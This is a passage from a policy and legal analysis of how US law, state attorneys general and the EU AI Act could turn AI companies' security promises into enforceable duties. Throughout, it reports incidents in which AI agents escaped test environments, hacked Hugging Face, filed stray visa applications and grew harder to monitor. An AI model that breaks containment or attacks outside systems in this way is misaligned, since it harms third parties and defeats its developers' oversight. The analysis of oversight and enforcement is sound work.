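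No bill introduced since the elections appears to copy the Accord's four layers into law. The Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only weaker state AI laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

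Other proposals respond more directly to the summer's incidents. Crowell & Moring list a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and another by Trahan, that would create grounds to sue the developers and operators of agents that hack. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report any loss of control over an autonomous agent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest. They want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes that agency as a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

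Companies are also drafting legislation. A leaked Anthropic bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act without first going to a judge. Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft, saying common federal standards made sense for incident reporting, among other things. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), which includes his reply, objects above all that the draft would override state laws without a strong enough federal standard in return. At least one signatory is therefore willing to let Congress turn something like the October demand into law, and the dispute is largely about what the states would give up.

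Congress may not have the votes for any of this. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and up to 290 representatives.

Committees can act sooner because they can subpoena documents without passing a law. Democrats have signalled that their oversight next year will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. From January, a House committee could order a signatory to produce its auditor's contract or the minutes of its board review. Such an order would have legal force, which the October statement seems to have lacked.

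### Whether companies can police themselves

Trump called the Accord "self-policing". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House announced the Accord. Clayton argues that candid talks keep the government informed at each step "without holding people back". This approach has also been faster than legislation. The Accord went from signature to agreed deadlines in 65 days, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, had not become law. Anthropic also reported the visa applications a day before anyone called reporting mandatory.

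IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, which relays an India Narrative analysis, argues that Washington will depend on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. The Commerce Department's testing unit could do some of that assessment, but officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

The summer's incidents support the critics' case. Self-policing depends on a company knowing what its models are doing, and some of the best-resourced companies did not. An external auditor could help if it can search the logs itself, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors. The administration still has a good point about speed, and Congress can legislate while the companies carry out their promises.

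Crowell & Moring warn that self-policing may also raise antitrust concerns, because the signatories meet regularly to discuss standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If a statute set the minimum standards, competitors would have less need to agree on them among themselves.

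## How consumer protection law can enforce a public promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the FTC the power to act on a broken security promise. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, 2018). The FTC can bring a deception case over what a company led its customers to believe, or an unfairness case over the harm it caused, regardless of what it told them.

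The White House announced AI companies' commitments in July 2023. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm comment, argued that the FTC could enforce them, though most coverage stressed that they were voluntary, and that the states have nearly identical powers. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Joining either scheme was voluntary, but a company that falsely claimed to follow its rules was deceiving people.

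### The two tests

The Act doesn't define deception. The FTC (1983) explained how it uses the word in a letter to a congressional committee, which sets out three elements:

- A company makes a representation, omits something or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

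The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. It judges the overall impression, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. This test began as soft law, in a letter from which two commissioners dissented. The FTC later attached the letter to a 1984 decision, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval, according to an outline on FTC law from NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers.

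Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the main basis for its decision. It therefore couldn't win an unfairness case just by showing that a developer had ignored government guidance.

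### Testing one security promise

Suppose a developer writes on the web page where it sells its models to businesses, "We use an independent auditor to check containment." Whether this claim is deceptive depends on what investigators find.

| What investigators find | Is the claim deceptive? |
|---|---|
| The company never hired an auditor | Almost certainly, because the claim is explicit and false |
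| The auditor only reads summaries written by the company's staff | Probably, because a reasonable buyer would expect an auditor to look at the systems or the logs |
| The auditor earns most of its income from this one client | Arguable, because "independent" could refer to ownership or to money |
| The auditor found that containment was failing, and the company left the claim up without saying so | Probably, because buyers would assume that the checks had found nothing serious |
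| The auditor did its job and a model escaped anyway | Probably not, because the company promised a check and the check took place |

An escape alone doesn't prove deception. Investigators who start from an incident have to find a claim that it contradicts, and a company that promised only to follow a process can often show that it did.

Vague promises are harder to enforce. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, or honest opinions whose limits buyers understand. If the developer had written "we take containment very seriously", the FTC would have little to disprove. But the FTC doesn't always excuse vague wording. It once rejected the argument that "electronic miracle" was harmless puffery for a television antenna, because the seller's other exaggerated claims led buyers to take the phrase more seriously. A claim of "robust" containment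 might likewise count against a developer if it appeared beside a list of specific safeguards that didn't exist.

When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC also considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A bank's head of security reading the sales page would probably know what containment is and expect an independent auditor to have access to evidence, while someone using a free chatbot to plan dinner might not notice the claim.

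Section 5 is poorly suited to promises made only to officials. If a developer falsely tells the White House in a private meeting that it has an auditor, it hasn't misled a customer, though lying to the government can break other laws. It is less clear whether Section 5 covers a promise made at a public ceremony. The FTC said in the Federal Register (2016) that one of its policies on deception covered only commercial speech within its authority, and that it uses factors from a 1988 tobacco case to decide what counts as commercial speech. A developer could argue that signing the Accord was a statement about public policy rather than an advertisement. That argument is weaker if the company repeats the promise to customers. Kelley Drye noted that at least some of the 2023 signatories had posted the commitments on their websites.

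The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business wouldn't make a claim unless it thought buyers cared, and it presumes the same of claims that significantly involve safety. A developer could still argue that the auditor checks models under test, which customers never use. When a test model breaks out, the victims are usually third parties, as Hugging Face was in July. This argument has some force for chatbot users but less for a company about to run the developer's agents on its own network, since weak containment in testing is evidence of how carefully the developer works. Investigators could look for sales presentations that mention the auditor, or for customers who asked about audits before signing.

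Deception and unfairness differ most in what the FTC must prove about injury. In a deception case the FTC doesn't have to prove actual injury, as the NYIPLA outline notes, and it treats a finding that a claim was material as a finding that injury was likely. An unfairness case requires substantial injury, and a missing auditor doesn't injure anyone, so the FTC would have to challenge the weak containment itself.

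Of this year's incidents, the attack on Hugging Face would support such a case better than Anthropic's stray visa applications. The applications seem to have done the State Department little harm, and the department isn't an obvious consumer. The attack did more damage, and Hugging Face could hardly have avoided a danger it didn't know about. The FTC would still have to show injury to consumers, who might be Hugging Face itself, as a business, or the people who use it. The developer would argue that testing dangerous abilities before release benefits everyone. That is true, but the fair comparison is with the same test on a properly isolated network, which would have kept most of the benefit. Rivals' public promises to isolate their tests would help show that the precaution was known and affordable.

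### How data security became enforceable

The FTC faced a similar situation with data security. It had no general statute on the subject, so it used Section 5 against companies that lost their customers' information. Two appeals court decisions show how far that approach can go.

Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details belonging to more than 619,000 people and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012 for both deception and unfairness. It alleged that the company had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where needed, while its privacy policy described much better protection.

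The appeal, *FTC v. Wyndham*, concerned only unfairness. Wyndham argued that it had never had fair notice of what security the law required, because the FTC hadn't written any rules. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It said Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that a court could weigh the costs and benefits of its security and find against it, not to a list of required measures. The judges pointed to a guidebook the FTC had published in 2007, which recommended against many of the practices in the complaint, and to the FTC's earlier complaints and settlements. None of these bound Wyndham, but they helped to show that it could have foreseen the case, as did its own first two breaches. Wyndham settled later that year, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

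The same reasoning would help the FTC against an AI developer that suffers a second or third escape. Before July 2026, a company could say with some plausibility that nobody had warned it about swarms of agents escaping a test environment. That defence would no longer be plausible after a well-publicised attack and October's federal guidance on incidents.

In *LabMD v. FTC*, by contrast, the FTC lost in court. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case because he saw no proof that substantial injury was likely. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect the information.

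In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, but they objected to the remedy. The order didn't tell LabMD to stop any specific practice, and it required an overhaul of the company's security without setting a standard that a court could apply. If the FTC later claimed that LabMD had disobeyed, a judge would have had to decide what was "reasonable" without guidance from the order.

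An order telling an AI company to maintain the Accord's "robust internal controls" would probably fail for the same reason. Only courts in the south-east have to follow the Eleventh Circuit, but a large developer could bring its challenge there, since the Act lets a company contest an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. An order that forbids test models from connecting to any address that two named officers haven't approved would be much more likely to survive. This gives regulators another reason to want precise promises, because the FTC can copy their wording into an order.

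### What a case could cost

A first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't usually bring a fine. The FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it wins, orders the company to stop. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it can't use that power to get consumers' money back. A company mainly faces penalties when it breaks a final order or a formal rule. The 2018 text of the Act sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $50,000. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

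Suppose an order requires a developer to keep an outside auditor and the developer goes without one for 90 days. At $50,000 a day, the penalty is $4.5 million, which is small for a company that takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. Violations that affect many customers can cost far more. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order.

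If the FTC wins a contested case against one company and issues a final order, it can also seek penalties from any other company that does the same thing with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. It can't do this on the basis of a settlement, and Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases settle. A settlement with one AI developer would show its rivals what the FTC expects, but it wouldn't expose them to penalties for ignoring it.

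### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The Accord had been signed the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). But the investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), so the Accord can't have prompted it.

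The order of events also limits how the FTC can use the Accord. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, but companies didn't make the Accord's promises until September. To show that a developer's claims were deceptive at the time of the attack, the FTC would need earlier claims, such as the 2023 commitments or the company's own marketing.

On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce documents or testimony before any lawsuit. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), which relays Axios's reporting. That article and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* both report that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials. In a deception case, the FTC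 would want to use these materials to compare what a company told its customers with what its internal records show. But records of incidents and safeguards would be just as useful in an unfairness case, so the demands don't show which theory the FTC favours, if it has chosen one.

A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation also includes METR, according to Infobae. Both companies used METR, an independent research group, to analyse incidents with their agents. An outside evaluator is well placed to tell investigators how much access it had and whether the company limited what it could publish, and those facts would determine whether a claim of independent checking was true.

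On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing the same day and warned in the filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

The FTC's investigation does not establish that either company broke the law. As of early November, the agency had announced no formal action against either company and had set no public date for the testimony, and no complaint seems to have followed since. FTC chairman Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions instead of acting on their own. If the evidence supports his account, a developer will find it harder to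 present an escape as an accident nobody could have foreseen.

### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general acted sooner. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. On 3 August, a group of 15 states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) stated that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The states told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the kind of test that had led to the attack until it could show it was able to run such tests responsibly. They treated a containment failure as a consumer protection problem, even though the immediate victim was another AI company.

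*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October. The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) put the number at "at least eight". Published counts vary between eight and nine, and including Florida's earlier case gives nine. Texas then filed its own suit under its deceptive trade practices law, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

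These cases are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. The states allege that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and coached people towards suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages and will keep improving them. No court seems to have ruled on the October claims as of early December.

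Security appears in the complaints as supporting material. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes a passage from Kansas about agents that accessed the internet without permission and hacked other companies. Nebraska wants a court to stop activities that could compromise private or government computer systems. Arkansas seeks limits on advanced testing and on self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. None of the reported claims is based on a specific security commitment, such as a promise to restrict access to model weights. The suits will therefore test whether a broad claim of safety can be deceptive, but they may do little to clarify how the law applies to narrower promises.

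The states do have an advantage over the FTC because they are asking for civil penalties immediately, without first having to obtain an order and wait for OpenAI to break it. They also have a political motive to act while Congress isn't acting. McLaughlin (2026), in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said AI companies were being asked to police themselves and that OpenAI had done "a very poor job" of it.

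### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

Deception law can treat two developers with equally weak containment differently. One might promise publicly that an outside auditor tests its network every quarter and then miss a quarter, while the other says only that it cares deeply about safety. The law would apply to the first company and probably not the second, although the first was more careful and more open. Lawyers at both companies will therefore keep specific promises out of their public statements.

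This is a serious objection, and the history of privacy policies gives it some support. Kelley Drye describes many of them as famously opaque or overly complex, even though the FTC had brought hundreds of cases over what they contained, so the cases evidently didn't make the policies clear. But the firm argues that opacity didn't protect those companies, because the FTC judged the policies by the impression an ordinary reader would get.

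Saying less also has drawbacks. A bank choosing between two developers will ask about containment, and a developer that won't discuss it will look worse if its rival can show an audit report. A company that wants to sell shares has to describe its risks to investors, as Anthropic did in October.

A company can also be liable for staying silent, because the FTC's deception policy covers leaving out a fact that people need to understand what the company has told them. A developer that advertises its agents as safe to run on a company network, while knowing that they have repeatedly broken out of tests, risks liability even if it never mentions containment. The FTC also notes that another agency's findings about a product may be material, so a developer that publicizes government testing would be unwise to hide a bad result. An unfairness case doesn't depend on what the company said.

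Deception law can't make companies describe many of their security measures, only tell the truth about the ones they choose to describe. The FTC accepts that not every omission is deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers. A developer that makes no safety claims and sells to customers who don't ask can therefore withhold quite a lot. Making companies reveal more would require a separate duty to disclose.

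Until then, the FTC's choice of cases will affect what other developers publish. If it first pursues a company that invented an auditor, they will learn to check their claims before publishing them, but if it first pursues one that honestly reported a missed audit, they will learn to stop publishing reports. Regulators can reduce that risk by being more lenient with companies that report their own failures, and by using their authority over unfair practices against the companies that promised nothing and caused the most harm.

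## How the EU uses its voluntary code to judge compliance with the AI Act

The EU has a statute that imposes security duties directly on AI developers, which the FTC lacks. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning companies that develop roughly the most capable models and put them on the EU market. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Article 53 adds documentation and copyright duties that also apply to providers of less capable general-purpose models.

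The Act requires adequate cybersecurity of signatories and non-signatories alike, but doesn't explain what makes it adequate. The EU Code's chapter on safety and security describes one way to meet this requirement.

### The security commitment

Commitment 6 of the chapter is less useful than the measures under it because it repeats the Act's standard almost word for word. Signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout the model's life to prevent theft and unauthorised release or access, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

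A signatory first writes a Security Goal naming the attackers its defences should withstand. The goal has to cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and anyone else the signatory should expect given what its models can do. A signatory whose model weights would interest a foreign intelligence service should probably expect an attack from one, but the code leaves that judgement to the signatory.

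The measures then depend on the goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists reducing the risk that attackers exploit vulnerabilities, keeping intruders off the network, protecting unreleased model weights and guarding against insiders. An appendix to the chapter is more specific. For example, companies keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and they run models in isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out. An inspector who finds a copy on a server missing from the register can conclude that the company has broken that measure without having to decide what "adequate" means.

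Companies can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For instance, a developer that keeps its weights on machines with no outside connection could reasonably skip some network controls. The drawback is that an inspector then has to judge whether the substitute works as well as the original.

The chapter can also become stricter without anyone rewriting it. Signatories to the July 2025 text accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk (European Commission, 2025). Suppose most leading developers begin to require two officers to approve every copy of their weights. A signatory that still lets one engineer make copies alone would have to explain why that is enough, even if the Code does not require two approvals. A voluntary practice at a few companies can therefore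 raise what the AI Office expects from the rest.

The Code's drafters could draw on existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices".

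Commitment 6 is mainly about protecting the model, so it covers only part of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone stealing a model. For failures like that, the AI Office would have to rely on Commitments 4 and 5. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories to these commitments promise to set limits on acceptable risk, keep risks within them, and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

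### What signing gives a company

Eight days after the Code came out, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines explaining the legal effect of signing it. If a company adheres to the Code, the Commission will focus on whether the company keeps the Code's commitments, and the company will benefit from "increased trust". The company also avoids having to devise its own method of showing compliance and persuade officials that the method is good enough. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties in that chapter.

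Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act or protect it from an investigation or a fine. The Code gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that officials must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

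If a harmonised standard specified how to store model weights and a company followed it exactly, the Commission would have to prove that the company's storage was still inadequate. If the company had followed the Code instead, it would have good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could weigh that against other evidence. The guidelines call the Code a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist, and none seems to exist yet for these duties.

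| The company's choice | What it has to show | Legal effect | What it can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the Code and follow it | That it keeps the Code's commitments | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Checks that focus on those commitments |
| Use its own method | How its measures meet the Act | None until officials accept the method as adequate | Possibly more requests for information and for access to its models |
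| Follow a harmonised standard, once one exists | That it meets the standard | Presumption of conformity | Officials have to rebut the presumption |

Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainty and overreach, according to RPC's *AI regulation*. A company that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. A company that keeps no register of its model weights, for example, would list that as a gap and describe what it does instead. Regulators therefore expect even companies that rejected the Code to explain where they depart from it.

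The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds on which the Commission can fine a provider: infringing the Act, failing to comply with a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring measures the Commission requested, and refusing access to a model. Breaking the Code isn't one of them, so if a signatory stopped keeping its register, the Commission would have to show that the company's cybersecurity had become inadequate under Article 55. The broken promise would be strong evidence of this, especially if the company hadn't replaced the register.

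Article 101 also says that the Commission "shall" take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but not whether they should raise or lower it. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments that a company has implemented as a mitigating factor, so a lower fine is possible but not required. Neither text entitles a company that signed the Code and then ignored it to a lower fine.

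### Reading the Code as if it were a statute

If officials check companies against the Code, someone has to settle what it means. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories have to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance.

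The report interprets the commitment as European lawyers would interpret legislation, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality (a requirement shouldn't go further than necessary to achieve its aim) and *effet utile* (lawyers should choose a reading that gives a rule practical effect).

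In a hypothetical case, a company asks the executive who runs its model tests to assure the board that those tests are safe. Even if the Code's wording didn't forbid this, its purpose would count against the arrangement, because an executive who checks her own work gives the board little assurance. A company with thirty employees might still be excused on grounds of proportionality.

The report also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but a company that ignores it will have a harder time arguing later that the commitment was too vague to follow. Wyndham faced a similar difficulty in the United States, where judges cited a non-binding FTC guidebook as a reason the company could have foreseen the case against it.

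### From dialogue to formal requests

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues to improve how companies assess and reduce risk. The Office planned to continue these after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

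Until then, officials depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the EU was already discussing access with OpenAI, but that cooperation with Anthropic was more difficult. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Officials also confirmed on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

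The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the press was reporting the requests by 26 August.

Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links that number to questions about copyright. The security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but the Commission didn't name those developers.

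Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the requests didn't go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

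The follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about the incidents themselves. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported requests to both companies in mid-October, after Virkkunen had convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that specific questions had been sent on 6 November. There may have been two rounds. The November date is more reliable for the detailed questions because Virkkunen's account is first-hand.

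The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

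### Whether companies had to answer

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but can't give a misleading answer, so lawyers who know that law could easily conclude that a reply was optional. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act, where a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. However, that rule covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, and the August letters concerned general-purpose models.

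Requests about models fall under Article 91, which makes no such distinction. The European Commission's *Article 91*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Companies were therefore legally required to answer, assuming the letters cited Article 91, as a formal request to a model provider must.

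Euractiv also reports that companies had a legal duty to answer the Commission's first request, but says the Commission would send a second before fining a company for not responding. Article 91 does not require a second request, so this seems to be the Commission's choice about how to enforce the duty.

The American demand of October 2026 also called for companies to disclose incidents, but it stated no penalty and didn't define an incident. The Commission's guidelines at least describe what the AI Office considers a serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of its weights by people or by the model itself. They are less clear on whether an attack *by* a model on someone else's system always counts.

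### What the Commission can do next

If written answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lets officials ask for access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and this access can go beyond what the company's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested.

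The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. In judging their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The Accord also calls for an independent auditor but doesn't define independence, so this list could help the signatories' boards choose an auditor.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take corrective measures, including steps to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This is the Act's most direct way to turn a company's promise into a legal duty. For example, a developer might promise to cut its test environments off from the internet. Once the Commission had adopted a decision making that promise binding, it could reopen proceedings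 if the developer broke it.

Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

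The Commission plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Both companies would have a serious defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market and not models still in testing, Punto Informatico reports. The site also quotes a Commission official who said that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could also show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In its defence, OpenAI could also argue that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines, although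 the underlying duties already applied.

Signatories to the Code promised to protect their models over the whole lifecycle, including development, so their promises may reach further than the Act does. But the Commission can fine them only for breaches of the Act. If a court decided that the Act didn't cover a model in testing, breaking a promise about that model would embarrass the company but not expose it to a fine.

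### Two complaints about the Code

Companies complain that the Code is voluntary only in name. A client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, uses the heading "The Code is King" because companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. The gap analysis adds to the pressure, since a company that rejects the Code still has to compare its own measures with the Code's. The Commission could also give the Code "general validity" across the EU by a formal act, although the AI Act doesn't specify what that would mean for companies that haven't signed.

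The Commission has a reasonable answer to this complaint. It says in its guidelines that officials will know less about how a non-signatory complies and will need to ask more questions. The company would have to answer those questions even if the Code didn't exist, because the duties come from the Act. Signing also hasn't spared companies from scrutiny so far. The two companies known to have received follow-up questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed.

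Safety groups have the opposite complaint. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, test results and computing power use. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

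This complaint is more persuasive. A signatory writes its own Security Goal, chooses some of its own substitutes for the listed measures and describes the results to the AI Office, while a non-signatory writes its own gap analysis. A request for information mostly produces another declaration. Even an honest declaration will leave out incidents the company hasn't noticed, as Virkkunen acknowledged in November.

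The Commission already has the legal power to check for itself, but it doesn't appear to have ordered an evaluation yet, and staffing may be part of the reason. Agence Europe reports that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit. The unit couldn't examine every advanced model in depth, but it could start with one claim that is easy to test, such as whether a company's register of its weights matches what is on its servers.

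## How US state laws and courts turn a company's framework into a duty

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, rather than meet a security standard set by the state. The state can seek a penalty if a developer departs from its framework. California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois then used the same core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

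Holding a company to its own framework spares legislators from deciding details such as how many people should approve copying a model's weights, and the company can improve its measures without waiting for an amendment. But because the company writes the framework, it also decides how much it can be held to.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in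 property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

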